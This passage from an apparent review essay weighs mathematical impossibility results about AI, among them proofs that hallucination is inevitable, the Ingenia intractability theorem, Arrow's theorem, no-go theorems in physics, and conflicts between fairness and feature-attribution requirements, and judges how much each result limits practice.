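3. Since the model can't check its answer in advance, it can generate anything at all, including falsehoods.

The first step is sound for idealized models with unlimited memory, but a deployed model always stops by the time it reaches its maximum answer length. The third step doesn't follow even for idealized models. For example, suppose a program runs any program it receives and prints "It stopped" if that program stops. No general method can predict whether it will print anything, yet it never prints a falsehood. A system can also check an answer after writing it and before showing it to the user.

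Other parts of the argument depend on unusual definitions. To prove that training data are always incomplete, Banerjee and colleagues imagine a model stating that some true facts lie outside its training data. They count this statement as a hallucination even if it is true, because the data can't verify it. In their proof that fact-checking must fail, it fails only when a model never finishes its answer, which leaves nothing to check. They illustrate the theory with a prompt that asks for endless countdown remarks before a five-word sentence. No finite text satisfies this request, and a model could correctly reply that the request is impossible.

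*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) shares their conclusion, but describes their arguments as more about detecting hallucinations than about how models produce them. That description is fair, and a model that can't recognize all of its errors may still make few of them.

### When the future differs from the past

Bowen Xu (2025) makes a less exotic case for permanence in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. He accepts that the diagonal proof is valid but thinks it proves the wrong thing. He doesn't consider an error in a world built to contradict the model a hallucination, and he thinks "I don't know" shouldn't count as an error. He adds that real prompts have a limited length, so their number is finite, and a large enough training set could in theory contain every answer. This is correct but of little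 practical use, because 26 letters and a space can form about 10¹⁴³ texts of 100 characters.

His own argument concerns induction. Some errors contradict the training data, and developers can in principle correct those. Others arise because several patterns fit the past equally well and the model picks one that later fails. Bertrand Russell's example was a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and still expects to be fed on the day it is slaughtered. In an open world, where the future may not resemble the past, no finite amount of experience can rule out such errors. A second model trained to detect them has the same problem, because it too must generalize to new cases.

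This argument covers more realistic failures than the diagonal argument does. It also applies to people, as Bowen Xu stresses. But it gives no error rate, and the turkey was wrong on only one day. How often a model errs for this reason depends on how fast its surroundings change. The argument doesn't establish how fast that is or how much harm each mistake does.

### From theorems to safety policy

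Brcic and Yampolskiy make the widest claim for results of this kind. Their survey lists more than forty, including Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system has every desirable property and a proof about containing a superintelligence. They call such theorems "guidelines, reminders, and warnings" for people who work on AI safety and policy. They argue that safety research should start from the hypothesized limits of AI and work back to current technology, because research that starts from the latest system is always catching up. They infer that nobody will ever obtain a 100% guarantee of safety, and they recommend systems that stay receptive to human input and whose actions people can undo.

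Planning from limits has an advantage when nobody knows what future systems will look like. But the limits must be genuine, and the survey's table marks several as unproven, including the claims that people cannot interrupt an advanced AI or obtain explanations from it. Brcic and Yampolskiy also examine a proof that people cannot control a superior intelligence. It rules out control in which the system takes every order literally and carries it out. They observe that the same proof would apply to controlling another human being, or oneself. Hospitals and armies operate without perfect control over their staff, so a policymaker needs to know how much control is sufficient, which the proof can't determine. Brcic and Yampolskiy raise a similar question in the survey's conclusion, where they write that probabilistic guarantees of safety are attainable and then ask, "But, how much is enough?"

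### Whether a model can simply abstain

The obvious reply to all these proofs is that a model can say "I don't know". Xu and colleagues respond that however many questions a model declines, any answer it gives to a question outside its training data is wrong in some formal world. That world need not be the actual one. For example, a program that answers a mathematical question only after finding a proof can answer any number of questions it never saw in training without ever being wrong, if its axioms are true.

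A system that always abstains makes no errors, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how large a set of questions an error-free system can be guaranteed to answer. The systems he considers must always reply "Yes", "No" or "Abstain", and only a wrong "Yes" or "No" counts as a hallucination. The result relies on pairs of computably inseparable sets. Two sets are computably inseparable if no program that always finishes can reply "Yes" to every member of the first and "No" to every member of the second, even if any reply is allowed for everything else.

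A standard example shows how such pairs arise. Some programs print 1 when they receive their own text as input, some print 0, and the rest do neither. Suppose a system S tries to tell the first two groups apart. We can then write a program D that takes the text of any program and asks S whether that program prints 1 on its own text. D prints 0 if S replies "Yes", and 1 if S replies "No" or "Abstain". Now give D its own text:

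- If S replies "Yes" about D, then D prints 0, so S is wrong.
- If S replies "No", then D prints 1, so S is wrong.
- If S abstains, then D prints 1, so S has declined a question that anyone could settle by running D.

An error-free S must therefore abstain on D. Adding the right answer about D to S doesn't solve the problem, because the improved system has a new D.

Imamura applies this to mathematics. In a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, the provable and refutable statements form an inseparable pair. Each of these statements has a finite proof or disproof, but no error-free system that always replies can answer all of them. A system that may run forever could, by searching for a proof and a disproof at the same time, but it would never finish on a statement that has neither. For harder pairs, even a system that may run forever fails. A practical system has to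 stop searching at some point, and it will sometimes give up on a statement that has a proof.

This rules out a system that never errs about mathematics and abstains only when a question has no proof or disproof. It doesn't make any particular question unanswerable, since a system can always search for longer. The limit also doesn't apply to some subjects, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can settle every statement. As Imamura says, the theorem doesn't estimate how often deployed models hallucinate. The proof is compatible with any error rate for a medical chatbot that abstains when it is unsure of a dose.

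### From one failing input to an unsafe system

Xu and colleagues call it a direct corollary of their theorem that language models cannot be used automatically for any safety-critical decision without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control. That conclusion needs further premises. The inputs on which a model fails must come up often enough in use to matter, or an attacker must be able to find them. The model's errors must also do harm before anything catches them, and more harm than the errors of whoever would otherwise make the decision.

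The theorem shows that failing inputs exist, but not how often they occur. It holds both for a model that errs on half of its prompts and for one that errs on one in a trillion, a rate that Suzuki and colleagues' result allows in principle.

The diagonal proof guarantees that a model will fail, but possibly only on questions too long to ask in practice. If the proof lists programs from shortest to longest, a 100-gigabyte model comes after roughly as many programs as there are texts of that size. The first question the model is certain to get wrong is then about 100 gigabytes long. Moving the model to the top of the list would make that question short, but it would also mean choosing the correct answers specifically to contradict this model.

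The missing premises are sometimes true. Xu and colleagues cite an airline that was liable for bad advice from its chatbot, and a hospital would have good reason to keep a doctor in charge of a model that often invents doses. But the evidence in these cases is the observed errors, which would be just as worrying without a proof. Xu and colleagues partly concede this in their appendices, where they accept occasional inaccuracies in tasks that need speed more than precision and list measuring hallucination risk as an open problem.

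News coverage can miss this distinction. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, from April 2024, opens with the lawyers fined for citing invented cases and then presents the diagonal proof. Xu and colleagues told the magazine by email that, for any language model, "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". The theorem establishes this only for a formal world that depends on the model. The article also quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who thought the proof appeared accurate but was too broad to give much insight into why models make particular things up. He pointed out that models also hallucinate in response to simple requests, which the proof does not explain.

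## The view that proved limits rarely bind in practice

The diagonal proof gives no error rate, and researchers who put measured results first consider this decisive. They would count a model's errors to find out how often it invents facts, and they give weight to a theorem only if it predicts something about that count. Their best mathematical support comes from Suzuki and colleagues, who accept that every model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs but prove that the total probability of those inputs can be made arbitrarily small.

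### An infinite set with almost no probability

Suppose we measure prompts in blocks of 100 characters. Half of all prompts fill one block, a quarter fill two, an eighth fill three, and so on, so a prompt of k blocks has probability 1/2ᵏ. A model answers every prompt of up to 20 blocks correctly and gets every longer one wrong. It fails on infinitely many prompts, but their total probability is

1/2²¹ + 1/2²² + 1/2²³ + … = 1/2²⁰,

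or about one in a million. If the model improves until it can handle 30 blocks, the figure falls to about one in a billion, and the set of failures is still infinite.

Suzuki and colleagues' theorem generalizes this. For any hallucination rate ε and risk δ above zero, and any source of prompts, there is a number of training examples beyond which a certain training method produces, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose hallucination rate is below ε. The training prompts must be drawn independently from the same source as the prompts the model will later receive, and each must come with an acceptable answer. The theorem assumes nothing about grammar or meaning. It doesn't require the right answers to be computable, so it holds even for a ground truth on which every computable model fails.

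A developer needs an assumption about input lengths only to know in advance how many examples are required. The developer must then know, for each length, a minimum share of prompts that are no longer than that, and this minimum must approach 100% as the length grows. Without this knowledge, the hallucination rate still eventually falls below ε, but nobody can say in advance how many examples that will take. No method avoids this problem, because Suzuki and colleagues prove that for any method and any fixed number of examples, some source and some set of right answers give an expected hallucination rate of at least one half.

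The training method in their proof is a lookup table that stores every prompt in the training data with its answer and returns empty text for any other prompt. It can go wrong only on prompts it has not seen, so its hallucination rate is at most the missing mass, which also sets the minimum for invented birthdays. For any fixed source, the missing mass approaches zero as examples accumulate. The two theorems are compatible because the birthday bound gives a minimum for a given amount of data, while Suzuki and colleagues describe what happens as the amount grows without limit.

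### The comparison with data compression

Mathematics cannot settle whether a tiny probability of failure is acceptable, and Suzuki and colleagues concede that the answer can depend on the application. They point to information theory, which has long accepted such failures. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, a foundation of the field, concerns how far one can compress data without losing any.

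Recording 1,000 flips of a coin takes 1,000 bits at one bit per flip. But if the coin lands heads 10% of the time, a run of 1,000 flips has more than 130 heads only about once in a thousand times, and 560 bits are enough to give every other run its own codeword. This code leaves out nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible runs, yet it works 99.9% of the time. Shannon proved that with long enough runs, the number of bits per flip can come as close as one likes to 0.469, the coin's entropy, while the probability of failure goes to zero.

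Engineers who use such codes don't worry that the list of failures is astronomically long. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can be negligible in the same sense, at least where people already tolerate this kind of error. They attribute troublesome hallucinations to the data or the algorithm, not to the diagonal argument.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The lookup table shows how much the theorem limits a system in practice. Let N be an upper limit on the number of texts of up to n characters, and let q be the share of prompts longer than n characters.

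1. Give up on the long prompts, which costs at most q.
2. Give up on the rarest short prompts as well, as long as their total probability is below q. Each remaining prompt then has probability at least q/N.
3. The chance that m examples all miss a particular one of these prompts is at most e^(−mq/N). The chance that they miss any of them is at most N times that.
4. Setting this chance to 2q gives m = (N/q) × ln(N/2q).

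The hallucination rate is then below 2q, with probability at least 1 − 2q. Suppose prompts use 26 letters and a space, and 0.4% of them are longer than 100 characters. The formula then requires about 3 × 10¹⁴⁹ examples to guarantee a hallucination rate below 1% with 99% confidence, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the cutoff were 10 characters, it would still require about 6 × 10¹⁹ examples.

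Suzuki and colleagues show that a better training method cannot fully solve this problem. Below a certain number of examples, which also grows exponentially with length, every training method has an expected hallucination rate of at least one half for some source and some set of right answers. This is because, if prompts are drawn evenly from twice as many possibilities as there are examples, at least half of the possible prompts are missing from the training data, and in the worst case the answers to the other prompts give no clue about the answers to the missing ones. The proof assumes that every training answer is acceptable, but they remark that it would essentially be enough for the most frequent answer to each prompt to be acceptable.

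This weakens the conclusion that bad data or algorithms are to blame. A shortage of 10¹⁴⁹ examples is as permanent as any limit Xu and colleagues proved. Suzuki and colleagues reply that real models don't need so many, because natural language has structure that a learner can use, and they recommend that researchers look for assumptions that reflect it. That seems right, but then their theorem can't explain why language models work. The theorem removes one argument that hallucinations are permanent, but the evidence that they are becoming rare in practice has to come from measurement.

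### Changing the rules

The computer scientist Ben Recht made a broader case against negative results in July 2025. He considered papers claiming that no method can predict some outcome from some data. A theoretical argument for such a claim depends on assumptions about where the data come from and how the prediction rule works, and a practitioner can change either. For example, a rule that only adds up weighted inputs cannot tell whether exactly one of two switches is on, but it can if it is given an extra input that combines the two switches.

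Tools are a current example of such a change. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* discusses a theorem by Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka, which relies on the fact that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. If a task needs more computation than that, the model can't do it in a single step. But deployed systems can write a program for the task and run it, and the theorem sets no limit on what the model and the program can do together.

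Recht was also unimpressed by experiments that report failure, since someone can always object that the researchers chose the wrong settings or an unfair baseline. He took competitions more seriously. In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers tried to predict outcomes such as school grades and evictions from detailed records of children's lives, and the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model. But he thought missing data or badly defined outcomes could explain this, and he admitted he didn't know what would count as compelling evidence that prediction is impossible.

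That admission exposes a problem for the view. A working system proves that a task is possible, but if people can explain away every failure, nothing could persuade them that a task is impossible. The view also helps only where the rules can be changed. Asking the owner gets around the limit on guessing a pet's birthday, but someone who has only the photograph can't do that. Recht's argument gives a good reason to look for a way around a theorem before accepting its practical conclusion, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

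### A proof that learning human behavior takes too long

Suzuki and colleagues count a lack of computing time as a fault of the algorithm, so their theorem does not rule out cases where a good model exists but nobody can find it in a reasonable time. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove a limit of this kind, that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable.

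They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can sample pairs of situations and human behaviors, free of error and bias, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program of limited size that behaves like a person. The standard is deliberately low. Ingenia needs to succeed only some of the time, and the program must choose a behavior that a person might show in the situation only slightly more often than random choice would. In symbols, the program A must satisfy

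P(A's behavior is human-like) ≥ (number of human-like behaviors / number of possible behaviors) + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

According to the "Ingenia Theorem", no method can do this in time that grows only polynomially with n. The proof turns a hard puzzle into a learning problem.

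1. The puzzle supplies random strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some small, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.
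2. Suppose a fast learning method meets Ingenia's standard. Run it on the puzzle, with strings as "situations" and labels as "behaviors".
3. Test the program it returns on new strings. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will find one that is noticeably better than chance. If none exists, nothing it returns can be. The test therefore solves the puzzle quickly, which contradicts step 1.

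Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only appears human-like, and that better tests will expose it. They extend this claim to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They are mainly concerned about psychology, where they think researchers are mistaking such systems for models of the mind.

### Guerzhoy's reply

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that step 2 is wrong because a method that learns human behavior need not be able to learn the puzzle's labels. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with human behavior as the data, but their proof allows data from any source that a fast program can imitate. If the method must handle every such source, the proof works, but it concerns the learning of arbitrary functions, and computer scientists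 have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are not learnable. If the method only has to handle human behavior, nobody has shown that the puzzle can take that form.

To show that the proof goes wrong, Guerzhoy applies it to other tasks. In one, human behavior is replaced with labels that record whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. The steps are unchanged, so the proof would establish that this trivial task is intractable too. It would also establish that classifying ImageNet is intractable, although a neural network learned to classify this collection of labeled photographs well in 2012.

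Van Rooij and colleagues have two possible defenses in their paper. First, they do not allow completely arbitrary data, since a fast program must be able to generate the samples. But this restriction still admits sources that look nothing like human behavior, such as the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. Second, they argue that real engineers face worse conditions than Ingenia, so the real problem must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy answers that van Rooij and colleagues made the problem easier in some respects but may have made it harder in another, because they require the method to work on data that no human would produce.

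A repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like", because one can't prove anything mathematically about an undefined distribution. One might look for a part of human behavior that is unlearnable, such as encrypting messages with pen and paper, since no learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy objects that hiding the key makes the problem uninteresting, while including people's intermediate steps in the data might make it learnable. The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, since a method suited to human behavior could succeed where a blind search fails.

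His objection to the proof seems correct. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, that human-like AI is learnable, and a flawed proof of either claim would not establish the other.

Van Rooij and Guest repeat their original conclusion in a 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, and in a Radboud University notice about the article, van Rooij warns researchers not to treat AI as "a cheat code". But to repair step 2, they would need to define the human data and prove that the puzzle reduces to learning those data.

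Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing them is intractable, he argues, either the standard belief about NP-hard problems is false or an exponentially unlikely event occurred. This argument is less convincing than his reply to the proof. Intractability describes how the required computation grows across a whole family of problems, and evolution needed to solve only one of them. He himself notes that particular cases of an NP-hard problem can be easy.

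### What the systems can do

Van Rooij and colleagues also write that existing systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem", a claim that can be compared with experience. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible replies of 100 characters. Even if 10²⁰ of them were suitable replies to some message, a random choice would be suitable with a probability of 10⁻¹²³. A chatbot that replied suitably to one message in a hundred would be far above chance, and current chatbots do much better than that. The theorem's standard concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so strictly speaking no test of this kind can refute the theorem, but the theorem also can't support a prediction about the next few decades.

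By late 2026, AI systems could also do work that human experts had failed to do for decades, such as finding the algorithm that refuted the 3SUM conjecture.

Despite such evidence, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, maintain that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because no model can capture the behavior of systems as complex as human beings. They attribute rising benchmark scores partly to flawed tests, developers optimizing for the tests, and contamination, in which test questions appear in the training data. These are good reasons to distrust a particular score, but contamination can't explain the 3SUM algorithm, since there was no known solution for a model to memorize. One discovery doesn't show that a system can do everything a person can, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that machine learning produces only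 superficial imitations of reasoning.

### When a limit starts to bind

Measurements of progress may not reveal a limit until the easier errors are gone. Suppose a model's error rate is 32% and developers halve the avoidable part every year. If all the errors are avoidable, the rate falls to 16% after one year and 1% after five. If 2 percentage points are provably unavoidable, the rate is 17% after one year and about 2.9% after five.

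| Year | Error rate if all errors are avoidable | Error rate with a permanent 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 16% | 17% |
| 2 | 8% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 4% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 2% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 1% | 2.9% |

After one year the cases are almost indistinguishable, and someone who extends the early trend will expect the errors to vanish in both. The permanent part of the error hardly matters if a safety requirement allows 5% errors, but if it allows only 1%, no amount of this kind of progress will be enough. Van Rooij and colleagues similarly argue that a method can succeed on simple situations and still need astronomical resources for complex ones. Success on simple tasks doesn't refute this, though their theorem doesn't establish it for human behavior.

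The objection is strongest when a theorem gives a number that can be compared with the current error rate. The birthday bound gives such a number, which was 18% in the earlier example with 100 million training examples. A model that errs 60% of the time can improve a great deal before the bound matters, but one that errs 19% of the time can barely improve without losing calibration. The diagonal proof gives no such number, so there is no particular error rate at which developers should expect to reach its limit.

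Shannon's theorem, which Suzuki and colleagues cite as reassurance, also sets a limit of this kind. For long runs of the biased coin, any code that uses fewer than 469 bits per 1,000 flips almost always fails. An engineer whose code uses 900 bits can ignore that limit for years, but it becomes the most important fact about the problem once the code is down to 480 bits.

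## The view that proofs show which requirement to give up

Once a system is close to a proved limit, developers can improve it much further only by dropping or weakening a requirement of the theorem. Some researchers think impossibility proofs are mainly useful for making that choice explicit. OpenAI gives up the requirement to answer every question. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly read the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to state a learner's inductive bias openly.

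### Arrow's theorem and Sen's response

This way of reading proofs is most familiar from voting theory. Suppose three people vote on how to divide a cake, and each wants as large a share as possible.

| Division | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Y | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Z | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Ann and Cara prefer Y to X, Ann and Ben prefer X to Z, and Ben and Cara prefer Z to Y. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting cannot rank them. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

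Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting methods have related problems. He considered every method that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group, and he set four conditions:

- The method gives a consistent ranking for every possible set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
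- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

No method meets all four conditions. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) explains that any method that meets the last three produces a cycle for some set of rankings.

Giving up the third condition allows the Borda count, which awards points for each place on a ballot. Suppose three voters rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, b beats a by 7 to 6. If the two voters then move c to the bottom, a beats b by 8 to 7, although no voter has changed the order of a and b. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the vote is for. Giving up the fourth condition leaves a dictatorship, which few people would consider a solution.

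In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) looked beyond the four conditions to the information Arrow's methods use. They use only individual rankings, because economists of the time thought there was no scientific way to compare one person's welfare with another's. Sen reports that the impossibility disappears once such comparisons are allowed. In the cake example, the rankings show only that each change benefits two people and harms one. If we can also say that a person with no cake is worse off than a person with a third of it, we can adopt a rule that helps the worst-off person first. That rule favors an equal division over X, Y and Z.

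The comparisons can be rough. Sen thinks we can be confident that Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't measure either amount. Knowing who is worse off is enough, even without knowing by how much. But precise measurements of each person's welfare don't help if we can't compare one person's scale with another's.

Arrow's theorem led to decades of pessimism about whether a society could make rational collective choices. Sen thought this pessimism was mistaken. A theorist singles out one method by adding requirements until only that method satisfies them all, and one more requirement may then leave none. A precisely specified method is therefore always close to an impossibility, but this doesn't make it fragile. Sen thought people should ask whether the requirements are reasonable. His own solution worked by using information that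 Arrow had excluded but that people do have, at least roughly.

### Assumptions that nobody listed

Physicists call impossibility results "no-go theorems". According to *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), such a theorem shows that certain assumptions conflict with a theory's predictions, "so that at least one of the assumptions must be abandoned". In *No-Go Theorems* (2021), the philosopher Dardashti argues that physicists have often drawn a stronger conclusion. He divides a no-go theorem into a goal, physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, the framework for the proof and, in some cases, background facts. The theorem shows that these conflict, but not which one to reject. Physicists have tended to reject the goal because the rest seemed to be established physics.

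His main example is a theorem that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967. Physicists had been trying to combine the symmetries of space and time with "internal" symmetries, which relate different kinds of particle. The theorem showed that under five conditions, only a trivial combination is possible, and most of the work stopped. In the early 1970s, three groups found a non-trivial combination, now called supersymmetry. They weren't trying to get around the theorem, and their first papers didn't mention it. Coleman and Mandula had assumed that the symmetries form a structure called a Lie algebra, but hadn't listed this as a condition. The three groups used a more general structure, which mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s.

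This history supports the view that a theorem need not end a line of research, but it also shows that the best way to continue may not be clear from the theorem. The assumption that mattered was not one of the five conditions, so a physicist who dropped each condition in turn would have missed it.

Dardashti adds that some assumptions have much better support than others. There is strong evidence that energy is conserved, but Coleman and Mandula defended one of their conditions by writing that most physicists believed it. A theorem's relevance also depends on the stated goal. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro, 2015) discusses John Bell's theorem, which constrains any explanation of quantum measurements in which causes act only locally. Cuffaro argues that some theorems of this kind are irrelevant to whether engineers can build a classical machine that reproduces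 the same statistics.

### A fairness conflict in numbers

The clearest case for this view in machine learning concerns fairness between groups. Suppose a bank uses a program to flag loan applicants who would default, and applies it to two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In each group, 80% of the people flagged would default (the program's precision), and the program misses 20% of those who would default (its miss rate). The share of applicants who would default (the base rate) is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

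In group A, the program flags 400 of the 500 people who would default. These are 80% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 100 of the 500 reliable applicants, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B, it flags 160 of the 200 people who would default and 40 of the 800 reliable applicants, a false positive rate of 5%. A reliable applicant is four times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B.

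In general, if b is the base rate,

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

If precision and miss rate are the same in both groups, only the first factor can differ, so the false positive rates are equal only if the base rates are equal or the program makes no false accusations. Alexandra Chouldechova published a proof of this kind in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published one the same year for calibrated risk scores instead of yes-or-no flags.

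The bank can choose which kind of equality to give up. Each row of this table gives up one and keeps the other two, with the figure for group A first:

| Requirement given up | Precision | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% |
| Equal miss rates | 80%, 80% | 80%, 20% | 5%, 5% |
| Equal precision | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |

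The bank could get the second row by randomly ignoring three out of four flags in group A, and would then lend to 400 people there who will default. In the third row, it refuses another 120 reliable applicants in group B without preventing any defaults or helping anyone in group A. The theorem doesn't determine which row is fairest, but working out the rows shows who would be worse off under each choice.

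In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) argue that practitioners rarely need fairness measures to be exactly equal across groups. They show that if small differences are allowed, many models satisfy constraints that seem incompatible, and conclude that fairness by several measures at once is "much more possible than was previously believed".

The formula shows when a small tolerance is enough. If the base rates were 30% and 20%, the false positive rates would be 8.6% and 5%, which differ by less than four percentage points. With the bank's base rates of 50% and 20%, letting each measure differ by five points is not enough. If precision were 82.5% in group A and 77.5% in group B, and the miss rates were 22.5% and 17.5%, the false positive rates would still be about 16% and 6%.

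Better prediction also shrinks the gap between the groups' false positive rates. With 95% precision and a 5% miss rate in both groups, the rates are 5% and 1.25%. But their ratio is still four to one, and it remains so at any accuracy short of perfection, as long as precision and miss rate are equal across groups. Someone who judges fairness by the difference in percentage points will therefore think the conflict is shrinking as prediction improves, while someone who judges it by the ratio will see no change.

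Replacing the requirements can also create a new conflict. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) measures fairness by how much people benefit from a resource instead of by error rates. It finds that guarantees that all seem to aim for equally effective allocation across groups are again incompatible.

### Explaining a refused loan

A bank may also want to know which facts about applicants matter most to its model. Some of these facts, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, are strongly correlated among borrowers. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking reflects the model, a stable one survives retraining, and a complete one places every feature above or below every other.

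1. Either feature can do much of the other's work. Depending on the random numbers used in training, some models rely more on income and others, about equally accurate, rely more on the debt ratio.
2. A faithful ranking must put income first for some of these models and the debt ratio first for others.
3. A complete ranking cannot call it a tie.
4. A stable ranking must be the same for all of them, which contradicts the second step.

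Caraker and colleagues checked their proof with the proof-checking software Lean. They also examined 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. For two interchangeable features, retraining reverses their order half the time.

They recommend giving up completeness by averaging each feature's importance over many retrained models and reporting ties. This takes about 2.71 × (σ/Δ)² models, where Δ is the true difference in importance between two features and σ is how much that difference varies from one model to the next. If σ is three times Δ, 25 models are enough. If the features are equally important, averaging over more models cannot separate them, so the ranking should report a tie. An alphabetical ranking would be both stable and complete, but it would give no information about the model.

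Which requirement to give up depends on who needs the explanation. US lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. An applicant has a good claim to reasons based on the model that rejected her, even if a retrained model would have produced different ones, which favors giving up stability. An auditor checking whether the bank's whole method relies on a stand-in for race should prefer the average ranking across retrained models, because a single model's ranking could be due to chance in training.

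### Measuring a limit by what would lift it

Some impossibilities are easier to overcome than others. In *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, Nakamura (2026) proposes comparing them by how much extra information would make the task possible without excluding any case or weakening any requirement.

One of his examples is a boundary dispute between two landowners. Several settlements are possible, and each owner knows what each settlement is worth to her but not what it is worth to the other. A good procedure would make honesty each owner's best strategy whatever the other does, choose the settlement with the largest total gain, leave neither owner worse off, and need no outside money. Economists proved in the 1970s that no single procedure meets all four requirements for every possible set of valuations.

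Nakamura shows that for two owners, it is enough to know the largest possible total gain to within a factor of two. If we know that it lies between $5,000 and $10,000, we can ask both owners for their valuations, choose the settlement with the largest total, and pay each owner the value the other reports for it, minus $5,000. (If the result is negative, the owner pays.) Each owner then gains the total minus $5,000, so neither can do better by lying. If the total is $8,000, each gains $3,000 and the remaining $2,000 goes to somebody else. If the total were really $12,000, each would gain $7,000, and an outsider would have to contribute $2,000. If it were $4,000, each owner would lose $1,000.

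If the owners also insist that no money leaves the pair, the amount subtracted must equal half the total gain, so we need to know that total exactly. Nakamura proves that less precise information is not enough in either case. The second impossibility is therefore more severe than the first.

A model needs the date itself, about 8.5 bits of information, to name a birthday missing from its training data. It needs only one bit, whether the training data included the date, to avoid naming a false one, although it then leaves the question unanswered if the date is missing. In this sense, the requirement never to state a false birthday is much easier to meet than the requirement to know them all.

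### Design rules and relabeled defeats

Guo (2026) tries to turn the view into a general method in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong. Guo counts an impossibility result as a "design specification" if it meets three conditions. A designer must be able to compute the boundary from known properties of the system, crossing the boundary must provably reduce performance by a stated amount, and there must be a practical rule for what to do at the boundary. The thesis lists sixteen such results.

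According to Guo, a transformer with 32 layers and an internal width of 4,096 can reason through about 27 steps before its accuracy collapses. A designer should let the model reason step by step on problems up to that length, check its work with repeated runs on problems up to twice that length, and hand longer problems to an external tool.

The figure of 27 comes from the formula 2.74 × ln(32) × √ln(4,096) = 27.4, which Guo fitted to measurements on twelve models from families such as GPT-2 and Llama. The theorem gives only an upper limit on how the boundary grows with the model's size, and it also depends on an assumption about the tasks. Under that limit, the boundary could double if the number of layers doubled, whereas the fitted formula predicts an increase of 20%. The rule may well be good engineering, but its number comes from measurements of particular models, and designers would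 need to measure again for new ones.

A more general objection is that any failure can be relabeled as a design choice. If a team cannot make a model reason reliably for fifty steps, it can announce a design rule against fifty-step reasoning. Guo anticipates this and says the method would fail if no definition could exclude trivial negative results while covering the main ones, if any of the main results turned out to be a rule of thumb instead of a proof, or if combining two results gave no stronger guarantee than either alone. An impossibility result whose only practical lesson is to avoid the problem would also weaken the method. Guo knows of no such result in the four areas the thesis covers. But handing a long problem to a tool is already close to avoiding it, so it is hard to imagine a result that would fail this last test.

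Two episodes in the thesis make the objection more serious. Guo tried to prove a joint guarantee for fine-tuning and document retrieval, failed, and described three obstacles. The thesis then calls this obstruction "formally of the same type as the other impossibilities". But Guo's own definition requires a provable loss of performance, and no theorem establishes one in this case.

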